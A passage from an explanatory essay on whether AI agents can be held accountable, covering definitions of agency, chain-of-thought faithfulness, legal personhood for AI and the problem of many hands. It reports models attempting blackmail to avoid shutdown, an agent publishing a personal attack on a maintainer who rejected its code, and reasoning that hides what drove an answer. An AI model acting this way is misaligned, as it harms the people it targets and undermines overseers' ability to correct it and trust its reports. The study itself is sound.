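The American philosopher John Searle made much the same objection at about the same time. Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay. Duarte d'Almeida thinks he was wrong to disown it for that reason. People who say "he did it" are typically ascribing responsibility, but Geach showed that this does not establish the theory that the meaning of "he did it" cannot be explained in the way one explains a description. He did not show that the theory was false, so somebody with other grounds for it may keep it, as long as they can also explain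 what the words mean after an "if". Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, also defends the essay, and finds even its most disputed claim, that ascribing an act implies responsibility, less mistaken than some critics supposed.

Timaite and Castelle are vulnerable to the objection if they mean that calling software an agent is *only* an act of ascription. They seem to mean this when they write that agency is an "attribution of one subject by another". But they could say instead that agency is a status, like being married. Maria's marriage depends on other people recognising it, but calling her married doesn't make her married. "Maria is married" is true or false, and it means the same thing in "if Maria is married, she has to tell the tax office".

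Treating agency as a status answers Geach's objection, but it means agency is no longer just a matter of how each observer sees things. Someone who says that Maria is married when she is single has made a mistake. If agency works like marriage, people can also be mistaken about who is an agent.

### Which comes first, the action or the account?

People are accountable for what they have done. We seem to need the idea of an agent to distinguish what someone has done from what merely happened to them. Defining an agent as something accountable would then be circular.

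Geach describes a community that punished even accidental killing with death. A man there fell off a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the victim's brother demanded his death. The chief ordered the culprit to stand under the tree and told the brother to climb up, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother was unwilling, and the culprit went free. The brother may still have believed that the man deserved to die, but he clearly knew the difference between falling on somebody deliberately and just falling. He could hold the man to account without thinking that the man had done it on purpose. Geach concluded that to ascribe an act to someone is to make a statement about its cause, although he admitted that he had no adequate theory of causation.

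Some philosophers explain action in terms of responsibility, rather than the other way around. Duarte d'Almeida lists several attempts between 1971 and 2012. They all depend on finding a sense of "responsibility" that doesn't already involve the idea of doing something, so these philosophers define the term carefully.

Alternatively, the circularity may be harmless. Buying and selling require each other, and children learn both ideas by watching people shop. "Agent" and "accountable" might be related in the same way. The definition would then be acceptable, but it would not help anyone decide what to hold accountable. For example, telling an operations manager that agents are the things people question would not help her decide whether to question the booking agent or the firm that built it.

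The hurricane example raises a further difficulty, because the natural explanation for why nobody holds Katrina accountable is that a hurricane can't consider reasons. We don't infer that hurricanes are not agents from the fact that nobody questions them. The practice of accountability seems to have requirements for taking part, and they look very much like capacities. This is compatible with premise 2, which is only that internal properties are not enough by themselves, but it does mean that those properties matter.

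Premise 2 has a more serious problem. A woman stranded alone on an island might build a hut, store food for the winter and change her plans when the roof leaks. Nobody is there to ask for her reasons, but she is surely still an agent. A defender of the argument will say that she could explain herself if a ship arrived. That is true, but this ability is a fact about her, and she has it even while she is alone.

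The two premises now need different meanings of "accountable". If it means that other people actually hold you to account, premise 2 is true, because that requires other people, but premise 1 implies that the castaway is not an agent. If it means being fit to answer for what you do, premise 1 is much more plausible, but such fitness may well be an internal property, which would make premise 2 false. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which requires a person's own decision-making to respond to reasons, is largely an attempt to describe this kind of fitness. The argument needs one meaning that makes both premises true, and it is hard to see what that would be.

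Krause takes a middle position, in which agency requires both initiative and an effect on the world, and the effect depends partly on other people. When she steps up to the lectern on the first day of class, she begins the course only because the students treat this as its beginning. What a person is doing can also depend on who is watching. As a student, Krause raised funds door to door with a young black man she calls David. One night in a rich white suburb of Boston he was late for his lift, and the manager told him he could at least run to the car. David answered that if he ran in that neighbourhood, people would think he had stolen a television.

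Yet Krause explicitly denies that agency exists only in social practices. David has to start running before anyone can misread what he is doing. A definition that lists capacities would describe David's part but leave out the neighbours'. The example supports a modest version of premise 2, on which other people help to make up agency. It doesn't show that they always do so by demanding reasons, since students who open their notebooks are not asking the lecturer to justify herself.

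### Technical terms and disagreements

AI researchers can defend their definition of "agent" against the charge of incoherence by comparing it to the definition of "work" in physics. A porter who holds a heavy suitcase perfectly still for an hour does no work on it in the physicist's sense, yet the definition is coherent. Physicists gave a familiar word a precise meaning, and they don't use it to decide how much porters should be paid. AI researchers likewise needed a word for systems that perceive their surroundings and pursue goals, and they stated what they meant by it.

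Timaite and Castelle object that researchers do not stick to the technical meaning. Their main example comes from experiments on whether language models deceive people. In some of these, researchers tell a model in the prompt that it wants to achieve something that would involve deception. Timaite and Castelle argue that this already treats the model as able to foresee how others will react, obliged to follow its instructions and entitled to defend what it does. It is no surprise when such researchers find deception. Timaite and Castelle compare them to the witch doctors of the Azande, a Central African people, who use divination to uncover a hidden intention.

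The comparison is unfair to at least some of this research. An experimenter can give a model a true piece of information and count how often it tells the user something false, without assuming that the model has any duties. It would be a mistake to infer from "the system pursues goals" alone that "the system is a liar", in a sense that implies blame, but critics have to find that inference in each paper they criticize. A physicist who docked the porter's pay for doing no "work" in the physical sense would be making a similar mistake, but this would not make the physical definition wrong.

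Timaite and Castelle also stress that people disagree about what counts as an agent. They cite an experiment by Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024) in which participants interacted with ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. Some saw ChatGPT as something like an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle compare this to Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, since people can also disagree about whether a machine is intelligent.

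Disagreement of this kind might show that agency is relative to the observer, or that some participants were wrong, as when two doctors disagree about an X-ray. Many relative terms are coherent. A woman from Lyon, for example, is a foreigner in Leeds but not in Lyon. Timaite and Castelle seem to prefer the relative reading, because they write that by their own standards language models "indeed are agents", though only for the researchers who ascribe the relevant qualities to them. If so, it is odd for them to suggest elsewhere that the agency of AI models is "fictitious", because a relative property can still be real, as the woman's being a foreigner in Leeds is.

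### Whether agency comes in degrees

Ahearn, advising researchers on what to study, wrote that it is "not useful" to talk of people having more or less agency, because "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". Timaite and Castelle go further and call claims of increasing agency nonsensical. They see such claims as an example of "commensuration", a sociologists' term for turning differences of quality into differences of amount. They suggest that commensuration comes naturally to AI researchers, who train a model by reducing a single number, the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones.

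But the theory behind Timaite and Castelle's own grid allows for degrees. Kockelman's *Agency* (2007) calls agency "multidimensional, graduated, and distributed". It defines residential agency, which is close to power or choice, as the *degree* to which someone can control a sign, such as a word or gesture, determine what it stands for and commit to an interpretation of it. Representational agency, which is closer to knowledge, is the degree to which someone can pick out a topic, characterise it and reason about it.

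Commenting on Kockelman's work, Enfield (2007) likewise wrote of "agency-diminishing" forces on speakers. He described an experiment in which the linguist Tomlin controlled where people looked while they described a scene. This determined whether they said "The red fish ate the blue one" or "The blue fish got eaten by the red one", so they had less control over their grammar than most speakers would suppose.

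Agency, like health, could come in degrees without having a single overall measure. If Anna has better eyesight than Ben and everything else is equal, she is healthier. But if she also has weaker lungs, there may be no answer to which of them is healthier until someone decides how much weight to give eyesight and lung health.

Several accounts describe AI agency as a profile across multiple dimensions. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung profiles a system by its goal-directedness, its autonomy, and its abilities to affect its surroundings directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons. Chai and Railton also use profiles and decline to rank agents on a single scale. On these accounts, it makes sense to say that one system has more agency than another if it is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none.

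Suppose the travel company lets its booking agent issue refunds and changes nothing else. The agent can now affect the world in one more way, and in that sense has more agency. Suppose instead that the company buys a replacement that plans further ahead but needs permission for every step. Nobody can say whether the replacement has more agency without deciding how to weigh planning against autonomy. Timaite and Castelle therefore have a fair point against giving an AI system a single score for agency, but not against every claim that a system's agency has increased.

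Adding accountability would not change this, because accountability comes in degrees too. An eight-year-old who breaks a window may have to say sorry, while an adult has to pay for the glass. Timaite and Castelle themselves say that people increasingly ascribe agency to AI systems now that language models are in wide use. If agency *is* what people ascribe, their theory implies that these systems are gaining agency.

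### The year of the AI agent

When Timaite and Castelle were writing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was predicting great benefits from AI agents that would join the workforce as virtual employees. Their paper ends with three questions for people who use such agents, and a forecast.

Timaite and Castelle ask whether you would praise or blame an agent for what it did. They think this would seem strange, or at least pointless, because current models don't go on learning from experience. They then ask whether you consider the agent truly answerable. You can easily get a model to explain itself, but the explanation may have little to do with what produced its output. The reasons in the booking agent's log are open to the same doubt. Finally, they ask whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return, or feel indebted if it gave you one. Anthropologists have long studied gifts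 as a source of obligation. To the extent that any of this sounded absurd, Timaite and Castelle could "all but guarantee" that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", just as 2024 had not been.

As a prediction about products, this has held up poorly. Chai and Railton cite a survey in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents. "Exploring" may not mean much, but they also describe AI systems already driving vehicles, making financial trades and proposing diagnoses. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if 2025 was slightly too early for the title, the people who expected agents to become useful were right.

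Timaite and Castelle could reply that they were predicting that people would not treat the software as accountable, not whether it would work. That prediction still seems right, since it is hard to imagine many programmers buying a present for their coding agent. But Altman had promised software that would do jobs, not software that would feel obliged to anyone. The forecast sounds bold if "the year of the AI agent" means what the companies meant by it, and is safe only in Timaite and Castelle's sense.

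Proponents of this argument also make a prediction that is harder to dismiss, that AI agency will become coherent only when people consistently ascribe accountability to AI systems or the law enforces it. Better software can't confirm or refute this, because the prediction depends on courts, regulators and users changing how they treat the software. Whether a machine could live up to that treatment is a separate question. For now, engineers, companies and regulators use "AI agent" in roughly the technical sense and mostly understand one another, which would be surprising if the phrase were meaningless.

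### Incoherent, incomplete or misleading

Timaite and Castelle need all three premises to show that AI definitions of agency are *incoherent*, and "accountable" must mean the same thing throughout. They also need to show that AI researchers were trying to capture the everyday idea of an agent, not just name a type of system. Even then, the definitions would only be wrong. Someone who defines a bachelor as a man who lives alone is mistaken but has not contradicted himself. AI researchers would contradict themselves only if they left accountability out of their definition and then relied on it. The criticism of deception research comes closest to showing this, but most of the definitions on the grid are from the 1990s and have nothing to do with those experiments.

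It takes much less to show that the definitions are *incomplete*. One important meaning of "agent" only has to include being answerable, as in Krause's contrast between people and hurricanes, and the usual definitions in AI have to leave it out. Babies and dogs are not counterexamples, because they can be agents in another sense. It also doesn't matter whether fitness to answer is an internal property, since the definitions leave that out too. The definitions do seem incomplete, but how much that matters depends on what they are for. An engineer choosing a planning method doesn't need a definition that covers accountability. The travel company's customers do, because they can't learn whom to ask about their rooms from a definition that covers only perceiving, planning and acting.

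The definitions could also be *misleading in public use*. This claim doesn't depend on a theory of agency, but it does require premise 3 and the assumption that people who hear the word "agent" tend to think the software can answer for what it does. Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will benefit from this belief, but they offer little evidence that people hold it. The participants who saw ChatGPT as something like an agent are a hint that some might. But Timaite and Castelle also cite experiments by Stuart and Kneer (2021) suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Researchers could test the effect of the word directly and fairly easily by telling two groups the story of the 200 cancelled bookings, calling the software an "agent" for one and a "program" for the other, and asking each group who owes the customers an explanation.

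## Whether an AI system can itself be held to account

Suppose the travel company tells the customers who lost their rooms to complain to the booking agent. They could get polite replies within seconds, with reasons for the cancellations and probably an apology. This looks like accountability, because the customers have demanded an explanation and received one.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, divides accountability into information, discussion and sanction, and thinks that too much of today's AI fails on all three. An explanation has little value if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with the act, even though language models make information and discussion look easy to provide. Sanction also achieves little if the judgement changes nothing, imposes no penalty on the agent, or falls on a copy that did something else. These problems matter even if a definition of "agent" can coherently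 leave accountability out.

### Reasons that match the act

A language model generated the reasons in the booking agent's log. Many models also generate a "chain of thought", step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought discloses what influenced a model's answer by slipping a hint into the question. If the model switches its answer to C after a researcher adds a remark pointing to C, but the chain of thought doesn't mention the remark, it has left out something important. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which language models frequently left out such hints. Some chains of thought also contain false reasons. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, models that receive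 the correct answer as a hint often invent a derivation that leads to it. They also make "silent error corrections", correcting a mistake internally but leaving it in the written steps.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also produce unfaithful reasoning without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study by Arcuschin and colleagues that looked for contradictions between answers to paired questions. A model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of those answers is wrong, and the reasoning given for it was probably made to fit the answer.

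Another test is to delete one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports the results of this test on 16 frontier models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on a set of medical questions. At least in those models, much of the text made no difference to the answer. The unnecessary steps may still have been true, just as a student who can do a sum in her head may write out the working correctly.

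*Lie to Me* (2026) does mention an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although that comparison used only one kind of hint. Chains of thought also tend to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps. This doesn't help much with the booking agent, because getting from "pending" to "unpaid" takes hardly any reasoning. The model could easily have chosen to cancel before generating any explanation.

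People's explanations of their own decisions aren't very faithful either. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) cite psychological research suggesting that we often don't know our real reasons and make some up when asked. They imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and can't say why, even in hindsight, but is still the one who has to answer to the patient. It would therefore be unfair to demand perfectly faithful reasons from a machine.

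Software even has an advantage over the doctor, because an engineer can change "pending" to "paid by transfer", rerun the same night many times, and see whether the cancellations still happen. The customers would learn more from this than from the log. But the engineer would then be giving the account, using the agent as evidence.

### Learning from being judged

People hold others to account partly so that they will do better next time. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, points out that running a language model doesn't change its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If the operations manager reprimands the booking agent, the model behind it therefore stays the same.

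The agent's memory can change, however. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on agents that run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt to them. A booking agent of this kind could store a note to ask before cancelling anything marked "pending", which would affect what it did the following week. This is a kind of learning, though anyone with access to the memory could delete the note. The developer could make a more lasting change by retraining the model, but the developer would then be deciding what the agent learned.

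Cranefield and Oren want to build software agents that take a larger part in accountability themselves, and they ask what an agent would need in order to give accounts and demand them from other agents. Such an agent would also need to work out in advance which records to keep in case someone asks for an account.

Suppose the booking agent had to account to an agent run by the hotels. The hotels' agent asks why 200 guests have disappeared, and the booking agent reports the "pending" labels. The hotels' agent replies that bank transfers take three days and sends a better procedure. The booking agent adopts it and rebooks the 140 rooms that are still free. Cranefield and Oren would call this redress, which they list as a remedy alongside sanctions, compensation and a guarantee that the failure won't happen again.

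They expect a rational agent to put more resources into goals that it has to account for, to avoid sanctions. They acknowledge that accountability can make people too cautious, but think that software designed to reason about accountability shouldn't have this problem. This seems optimistic, because an agent can also avoid sanctions by giving accounts that satisfy the forum, which may be easier than performing well. Given the evidence on faithfulness, the hotels' agent would be unwise to trust the booking agent's account of anything it couldn't check.

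Vallor and Vierkant dispute the philosopher Gogoshin's view that a machine is a responsible agent if it can reliably behave according to moral norms. They argue that responsibility is a skill that people maintain by understanding why others object to what they do. They compare it to being good at mountain biking rather than to being lactose intolerant. On their view, engineers who give a machine better tendencies don't make it responsible, just as steering an asteroid away from Earth wouldn't make the asteroid responsible.

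The asteroid clearly can't be held to account, because nobody can explain to it why it should turn. A language model can at least process an objection and produce a relevant reply. Vallor and Vierkant would say that it does so without understanding the objection, but this is much harder to establish for a language model than for the asteroid.

### Something to lose

Dai doubts that we could impose any penalty on a language model, even if we could blame it. An engineering manager interviewed for *No One to Blame* likewise said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The travel company could delete the booking agent, but deletion would be a punishment only if it mattered to the agent.

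Vallor and Vierkant think that AI's having nothing to lose is a bigger problem than people's inability to fully understand or control it. They start from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we hold each other responsible through emotions such as resentment and gratitude. These emotions can improve future conduct. For example, a patient's pained reaction to a wrong diagnosis may lead a doctor to check more of her guesses with a colleague. The reaction has this effect because the doctor and patient are vulnerable to each other. The patient's health depends on the doctor's care, and the doctor may lose her reputation, income and confidence.

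Now suppose the patient uploads test results, and an autonomous system returns a wrong diagnosis that leaves him permanently disabled. The software can't feel his anger. The professionals behind it could, but each belongs to a large team and none has met him, so it isn't clear who should face him. Vallor and Vierkant change the story so that one medic invented, built and deployed the system alone. She may understand the error no better than anyone else, but she is obviously the person who must answer to the patient.

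This last version of the story is good evidence that ignorance isn't the main obstacle. It also suggests that the solution lies with people, because only the people around the machine differ between the two versions.

One objection is that companies don't have feelings either, yet a fine can change what a company does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, apply the same logic to AI. A competent AI agent will avoid a sanction that would set back its goals, whether or not it is conscious. They also mention experiments in which AI models, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those models behaved as though they had something to lose, but the experiments also suggest that such an agent might do something worse to escape judgement.

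Having goals may be enough for an AI system to be held to account if sanctions are only meant to deter, but it is not enough if accountability is also supposed to let people who were harmed confront someone who can be sorry. A customer who missed her sister's wedding because her room was cancelled would get little comfort from learning that a sanction had set back a program's goals.

### Copies and versions

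No one can sanction an agent without first finding it. Arbel and colleagues imagine that in 2030 you let an AI agent speed up your home internet. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model, a group of small open-source agents and your smart speaker. Three months later, the FBI visits you because your network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that authorised the change. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors were involved. The original and its copies might count as one agent or eighteen.

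"Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human, while "thick" identity separates one AI agent from another. The law needs thin identity to reach the people who make and use AI agents. If it is to sanction the agents themselves, it also needs thick identity, because sanctioning the wrong agent won't deter the one that acted.

Thin identity is easy to establish for the booking agent, since everyone knows which company was running it, but thick identity is harder. Suppose twelve copies of the agent worked through different parts of the list, and all 200 "pending" bookings were in one copy's part. The other eleven cancelled nothing, but they have the same weights and would have done the same thing. Preventing a repeat would therefore require correcting all twelve, even though only one could be punished for the cancellations. If the integrator then replaces the model on Saturday but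 keeps the agent's name, memory and permissions, it isn't clear that the agent responsible still exists.

Leibo and colleagues think the practical question is whether an agent is "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences. People can be identified by their bodies and identity documents, and companies can be reached at their registered offices. An AI agent could have an entry in a public register or a cryptographic identity. Either would help the hotels find the right agent, but wouldn't settle whether Monday's agent deserves blame for what Thursday's did.

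### Accountability without responsibility

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two broad camps in the debate about whether AI can be a moral agent. One holds that a sufficiently complex machine could have the necessary capacities, and the other that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders tried to avoid this dispute by defining moral agents without reference to free will, mental states or responsibility.

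For Floridi and Sanders, an agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be able to change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer chooses to describe. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold rules out cancelling a paid booking, a single cancellation would make a booking agent evil. "Evil" here has little to do with malice, and Floridi and Sanders themselves write of "mind-less morality".

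Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to dogs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life, and another dog can wreck someone's furniture. We correct or punish dogs without considering them morally responsible, and Floridi and Sanders think we can likewise hold a program accountable by modifying or deleting it. They see it as an advantage that people would no longer feel they must always find a human to blame.

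Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues that computer systems carry out the intentions of the people who design and use them, and that treating the systems as independent moral agents draws attention away from those people. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* makes a related objection by comparing the user's view of a program with the designer's. It argues that a program is not a moral agent if its behaviour is controlled by a table it can't modify, and that the designer is then fully responsible for what the program does. This argument is convincing for simple programs but less so for language models, because a developer can't tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights.

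Floridi and Sanders also mean less by "accountable" than Bovens does. A dog can't explain what it did, and their artificial agents don't have to give anyone reasons either. The agents are open to correction, so they can be accountable in this sense without being answerable at all. The travel company could achieve this kind of accountability by fixing the software, even if its customers never heard about it.

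### Companies and machines

Some philosophers think that machines could be fully responsible, as companies arguably are. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* attributes such a view to Christian List, and Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks why we shouldn't hold machines responsible if we already hold companies responsible, since companies aren't human either. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit gave three conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible:

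1. It faces a choice between doing something good or bad, right or wrong.
2. It has the understanding, and the access to evidence, that it needs to judge the options.
3. It has the control that it needs to choose between them.

Dai applies these conditions to AI. She accepts that a language model may meet the first two when it generates one text rather than another, but doubts that it has enough control. A model does not do action A by generating the sentence "action A is better". Dai was writing in 2024 about models that mostly produced text, and her doubt is weaker for agents that use tools, such as the booking agent, which cancelled the bookings itself.

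In the booking case, the second condition is more of a problem. The agent had no evidence that customers were paying by bank transfer. A human clerk in the same position would have a decent excuse, though her manager might ask why she didn't check with someone before cancelling 200 bookings in one night.

The comparison with companies also has a weakness. A company can understand a complaint, and perhaps feel shame, because its employees can, but a program has no employees. Someone who accepts that companies are responsible may therefore still deny that programs are.

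Dai thinks that List and Pettit's approach relies on a "mechanistic" idea of agency, in which an agent takes in information and acts on it to achieve its aims. She contrasts this with "volitional" agency, which she takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. According to Taylor, people consider both which action will have the best results and what kind of person an action would make them. A soldier, for example, may stay at his post because he wants to be brave. Taylor adds that people have purposes of their own, whereas a machine's purposes come from its users. A computer is calculating the payroll only because somebody uses it for that. If someone else ran the same program to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi.

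Dai concludes that AI systems are not volitional agents. She considers "constitutional AI" as a possible counterexample. In this training method, a model evaluates answers against a written list of principles. This is a little like asking what kind of model to become, but people wrote the principles. That may not settle the matter, since children don't write the principles they grow up with either. Dai also admits that nobody can verify whether a system has purposes of its own.

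Dai therefore recommends looking elsewhere for accountability. We hold doctors to professional standards without first deciding whether they are good people, and we could judge a medical AI system by similar standards. For questions about values, she would examine the people who contributed to a system and whether they made their decisions by a legitimate process.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues more directly that language models can't be morally responsible. Keshet holds that responsibility requires commitments. Someone who makes a promise knows what would count as keeping it, and can admit to having broken it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and usually picks one partly at random. Given the same instruction, the booking agent might cancel on one run and ask first on another. Keshet denies that this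 is a choice, because the model doesn't endorse either outcome as its own.

Keshet is surely right that randomness isn't choice. But the random step comes at the end, after a great deal of computation, and the fact that this step isn't a commitment doesn't rule out commitments elsewhere. Keshet also argues that models learn only statistical patterns from predicting text and generate nothing of their own during training. This is true of the first stage of training. Many reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate whole answers and the training process adjusts them according to how well the answers score. That may not give a model commitments, but it weakens the argument from training.

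### Making an AI system a legal person

The law could make an AI system accountable before this debate is settled. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. For example, an AI system might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent for holding an AI system itself to account is the arrest of ships. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't turn up to defend it, a court can order the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies.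 If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

Arbel and colleagues have a more detailed proposal, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Humans would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The proposal would provide thin identity by requiring a digital certificate for every action on the A-corp's behalf, so anyone could trace the action to the A-corp and then to its registered owners.

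Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and they would hold both through A-corps. The systems in charge would therefore be careful to share control only with systems that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. In the long run, the survivors would be fairly unified agents that obeyed the law because damages would cost them money. This argument rests on a forecast about how AI-run firms would compete. It also assumes that the systems have lasting goals, but an agent whose only task is to clear a list overnight may have no use for money once it finishes.

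A more practical objection is that A-corps would help owners escape accountability. Suppose that an A-corp runs the booking agent and has $5,000 in its account, while finding new rooms for 60 customers costs $18,000. The customers sue and get the $5,000. Under the proposal, the owners could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but here they persuade the court that they couldn't. The customers are therefore left $13,000 short, even though they have held an AI system to account. The owners keep the profits that the A-corp has already paid them, register another A-corp and run a copy of the same software.

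Copying also weakens the comparison with ships. Arresting a ship works because ships are expensive and can't be in two ports at once, whereas arresting software achieves little if someone has a copy. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring A-corps to hold minimum capital or buy insurance. But then the customers' protection would come mainly from money that humans had to put aside, which a court could reach without treating the software as a person.

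### Do people blame machines?

Accountability also depends on what the people who judge are prepared to do. In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) investigated whether people who blame a computer mean it. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each. They had tried to recruit equal numbers of women, but too few were studying the subject.

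The students considered two stories. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, an error led a computer to reject a qualified job applicant. Friedman and Millett also varied how much a human was involved. In the radiation story, the system was fully automatic in one version, a hospital orderly operated it in another, and the attending physician oversaw it in a third.

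Most of the students (79%) thought that computers could make decisions, 45% thought that they could have intentions, and 83% attributed at least one of these aspects of agency to them. But on average, only 21% of the students, or about six people, consistently held the computer morally responsible for the error. This percentage didn't differ significantly between the stories or with the amount of human involvement.

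When students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the events that led to the harm, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. The students who blamed the computer may therefore have meant only that it caused the error. Students who declined to blame the computer nearly always said that it wasn't the sort of thing one could blame.

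With so few students, the study could have detected only a large difference between the conditions. The students were also judging programs that followed explicit rules, as many of them pointed out in the interviews. People who have just argued with a language model may react differently.

*No One to Blame* reports 27 interviews with AI professionals, including engineers, lawyers and researchers. In several, the interviewee reacted much as most of the students had and flatly asserted that one can't sanction an AI system. One professor of computer science said that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. Floridi and Sanders drew the opposite lesson from dogs. The professor's view fits the 2021 experiments in which people tended to look for a human to hold accountable when a robot did harm.

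A recent incident suggests that people may treat an AI agent differently when they meet it in public and can't see anyone behind it. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for building AI agents, proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing graphs. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, though this is one man's estimate about his own case. Those commenters treated the agent as a party to the dispute with a grievance of its own, which is not the same as holding it responsible.

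Their reaction also seems to have depended on where they first read about it. Comments favouring the agent appeared mainly in discussions that linked to its blog, and much less in those that linked to the maintainer's account or the original exchange about the code. The agent presented itself online as a scientific coding specialist with a human-sounding identity. For more than a week, nobody could find out who was running it.

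## The problem of many hands

The matplotlib maintainer needed to find one person and could not for more than a week. Anyone investigating the 200 cancelled bookings would have the opposite problem, because they could quickly find a developer, an integrator, a payment provider, an operations manager, a finance department and an employee, all of whom contributed and have something to say in their own defence. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about governments, but people who study computing and AI agents have since borrowed the idea.

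The name alludes to the problem of "dirty hands", in which a politician may have to do something in office that would be wrong in private life. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, complains that writers on dirty hands tend to imagine a leader who gathers the information, agonises, and carries out the decision alone. In a modern government, many officials contribute to a policy in many ways, and it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result.

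### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

One common response is to hold the highest-ranking person responsible. The travel company's chief executive would then answer for the cancellations, even if she had never heard of the approval screen. This makes somebody answerable, but Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the ritual often cuts short the search for the people who did more to cause the failure. In the travel company's case, the operations manager who switched off the approval screen might escape scrutiny.

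This hierarchical model works better for accountability than for blame. Someone senior may well be the right person to explain a subordinate's mistake, but that does not mean she is to blame for it, or that nobody else is.

The other common response is to blame the whole organisation. Thompson objects that this makes all its members equally blameworthy or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. A clerk who sent three warnings about the approval screen would be in the same position as the manager who ignored them. *Research funders’ roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of how clinical research gets put into practice, warns of a practical problem too: a task for which a whole team is responsible may become no one's responsibility.

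Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, though not to fining companies. He objects partly because individuals bear many of the consequences anyway, and individual officials have to carry out any reforms.

Thompson prefers to assess each person's responsibility separately, using the familiar conditions of causation, knowledge and freedom, which allow for degrees. He does not think that degrees of fault have to match shares of compensation, so the manager can be more to blame than the employee without anyone having to work out that the manager owes 70% of the hotel bill.

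### When nobody knows who, and when there is nobody

Thompson wrote that many hands make it "difficult even in principle" to identify who is responsible. That could describe two quite different situations.

Suppose the travel company kept no record of who switched off the approval screen, and five managers had the password. One of them did it, but nobody can tell which. Better records would solve this problem. But if everyone involved acted reasonably given what they knew, even perfect records would only confirm that nobody is to blame.

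Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, and his colleagues define the problem of many hands as arising when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. Philosophers also call this a responsibility void. The definition fits the case with perfect records. The case of the missing password record seems not to count, because one of the managers really is responsible. The word "reasonable" makes this a little less clear, since it would hardly be reasonable to blame any of the five without knowing which one did it.

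The definition also assumes that a collective can be responsible when its members are not, which is controversial. Giubilini and Levy (2018), in *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?*, argue that most talk of collective responsibility refers to some form of individual responsibility. "Exxon is responsible for climate change" may be shorthand for a claim about its senior executives, or it may describe the company as if it were one large person. Giubilini and Levy think that genuinely collective responsibility exists only where people act jointly.

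The contributors to the cancellations did not obviously act jointly, and the developer had never heard of the travel company. Van de Poel and colleagues allow for loose collectives whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. That expectation is plausible for the travel company and the integrator, who were already doing business with each other, but much less so for the developer, whose model may be running in thousands of other companies.

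According to van de Poel and colleagues, whether a responsibility void is a moral problem depends on why we want to assign responsibility. If a travel company's customers only want their money back, the company can pay them without anyone being to blame, but the void matters much more if they want someone to admit having treated them badly.

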